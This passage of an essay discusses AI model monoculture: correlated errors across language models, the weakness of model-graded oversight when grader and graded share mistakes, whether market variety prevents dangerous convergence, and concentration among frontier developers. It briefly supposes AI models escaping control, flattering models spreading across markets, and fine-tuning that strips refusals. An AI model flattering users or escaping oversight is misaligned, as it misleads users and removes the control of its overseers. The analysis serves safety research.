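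The average does not show whether models fail on the same questions. Suppose ten models each fail on 2% of questions. If they are copies of one another, a user cannot get a good answer to 2% of questions from any of them. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together on about one question in 10¹⁷. Population-level alignment is 98% in both cases.

Supporters of outside development argue that a varied population protects against shared flaws. This requires the models to fail in different places, and the evidence suggests that they often do not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same answer.

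| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if chosen at random | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. On Hugging Face, models with the same architecture agreed about 8 points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more often. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One HELM pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

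*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It compared each of 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, so that shared ancestry or distillation within a company could not explain the result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies or model families may overstate how varied a group of models is.

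Shared errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. If five programs each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, a majority of them will fail together in only 0.9% of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the programs tended to fail the same tests. A majority vote of five captured less than half of the improvement that independent programs would have given. With that smaller improvement, the majority in the 10% example would still fail in more than 5% of cases. People have the same weakness to some degree. Knight and Leveson found decades ago that programmers working separately from one specification made many of the same mistakes.

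Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its method ranked highest. With 20 firms choosing at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that difference is justified, because firms that judge well should agree about which applicants are unqualified. The 20% figure therefore measures how strongly the models agree, but not how often they misjudge the same applicants.

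*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline for independence and on which models and questions researchers compare. Suppose two unrelated models answer every easy question correctly and every hard one incorrectly, and half the questions are easy. A baseline built only on their 50% accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions, but this happens on all of them. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering only questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than chance. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline, and the excess agreement is smaller than the table suggests.

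That objection does not easily explain why agreement rises with shared architecture or a shared developer. It also doesn't change the practical result, because asking a second model to check the first helps little if both give the same tempting wrong answer.

These tests measure factual and coding mistakes. It is less certain whether models also share failures of honesty or restraint, though derivatives of one base model probably do, since they can inherit tendencies that its developer never saw. A hundred fine-tunes of one Qwen model therefore offer much less protection than a hundred separately trained models would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* adds that many different models could do a task equally well, but that training often doesn't produce them unless someone sets out to.

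Relatedness can also make testing less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A tester who uses a Qwen model to grade a Qwen derivative may therefore overlook flaws the two share.

### Whether varied tastes prevent convergence

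The AI market offers some support for Boudry's claim that varied tastes make AIs less likely to converge on one dangerous type. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, so customers may keep paying for both even if one is better on average.

The Price equation offers a way to test the argument because, as Gardner notes, selection can be divided into selection between groups and selection within them. Suppose legal work, coding and companionship are equally large markets, and half of the use in each goes to models that flatter. If flattering models grow by 20% in every market and the others don't grow, the flattering models' share of all use rises from 50% to 54.5%, even though lawyers want formal prose and companionship users want jokes. If flattering models instead grow by 20% in companionship, shrink by 20% in legal work and stay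 level in coding, their overall share remains 50%.

Boudry's argument therefore holds for traits that some markets reward and others punish, but it fails for a trait that every market rewards a little. We don't know whether the desire to dominate is such a trait, and his expectation that most users would reject it seems reasonable. Flattery is more likely to be one, since people in many markets enjoy it.

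Evidence from real models only partly supports his argument. Laufer and colleagues' comparison of sibling fine-tunes suggests that outsiders tend to make the same changes, at least in how they describe their models. The agreement among accurate models also suggests that models become more alike when every developer pursues the same goal, even without a common owner. Neither finding concerns selfishness or dominance, and there seem to be no measurements of these traits across a large population of derivatives.

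A common origin can preserve good traits as well as bad ones. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were domestic. AI models that escaped control might likewise keep much of the docility their developers trained into them. This is less reassuring for models than for dogs, because a little ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, much faster than a dog could lose its temperament.

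Variety also has a drawback that Boudry's argument leaves out. If each independent lineage has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous, then with one lineage there is a 1% chance that every model is dangerous and a 99% chance that none is. With 100 lineages, it is almost impossible for all of them to be dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one is. The expected share of dangerous lineages is 1% either way. Variety is therefore better when the main worry is a failure that affects every model at once, and worse when one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

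### Who decides what aligned means

The effect of one developer's standards depends on how many developers there are. Goldstein and Salib count about four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. They expect competition to continue, mainly because companies slightly behind can catch up cheaply. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, which performed much better, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research that made the training cheap, but Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now use the results.

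They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They add that each further improvement at the frontier requires a much larger increase in computing power, so a company that spends far less can stay close behind.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see stronger forces toward concentration. They accept that competition was fierce when they wrote, as 16 organisations had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. But they compare the AI market with online platforms in the early 2000s, where years of costly competition left only a few companies. The rising cost of the best models reduces the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, although the market is also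 growing.

Their most distinctive argument concerns what they call an intelligence feedback loop. A company with the best private models can use them to build the next ones faster, so its lead may grow with each generation. If a model eventually improved itself without human help, the leader might leave everyone else behind.

Goldstein and Salib object that Korinek and Vipra wrote before DeepSeek's breakthrough and before training through trial and error on hard problems became the main way to improve models. That method makes user data less important, so a large customer base is less of an advantage. This is a good reply to the comparison with online platforms, but Korinek and Vipra had already called user data a minor source of improvement, and the feedback loop doesn't depend on it. Goldstein and Salib's account has so far fit the market better, but it would no longer fit if the leaders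 began to improve faster than their rivals could follow.

Even with competition, only a few organisations would decide how the most capable models should behave. Goldstein and Salib are concerned with prices and innovation, but four companies can compete on price while their models give similar answers about politics or religion. Open models widen the choice because most of their prominent developers are outside the group of four, and because third parties can change how the models behave. For example, a hospital that finds a model too cautious about drug doses can fine-tune it without asking the developer, but so can someone who wants help poisoning a person.

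Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could one day do most intellectual work, the companies controlling it could gain unprecedented economic and political power. Competition policy would then limit that power as well as keep prices low. But they recognize that competition can tempt developers to neglect safety, and that open release, which helps competition, would no longer be feasible if models posed severe risks.

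If that point comes, outsiders would still have the older open models, and only a few companies would decide how the strongest ones behave. Filtering training data might still let developers publish some capable models, but it would not help with an ability such as hacking that depends on programming skill legitimate users want.
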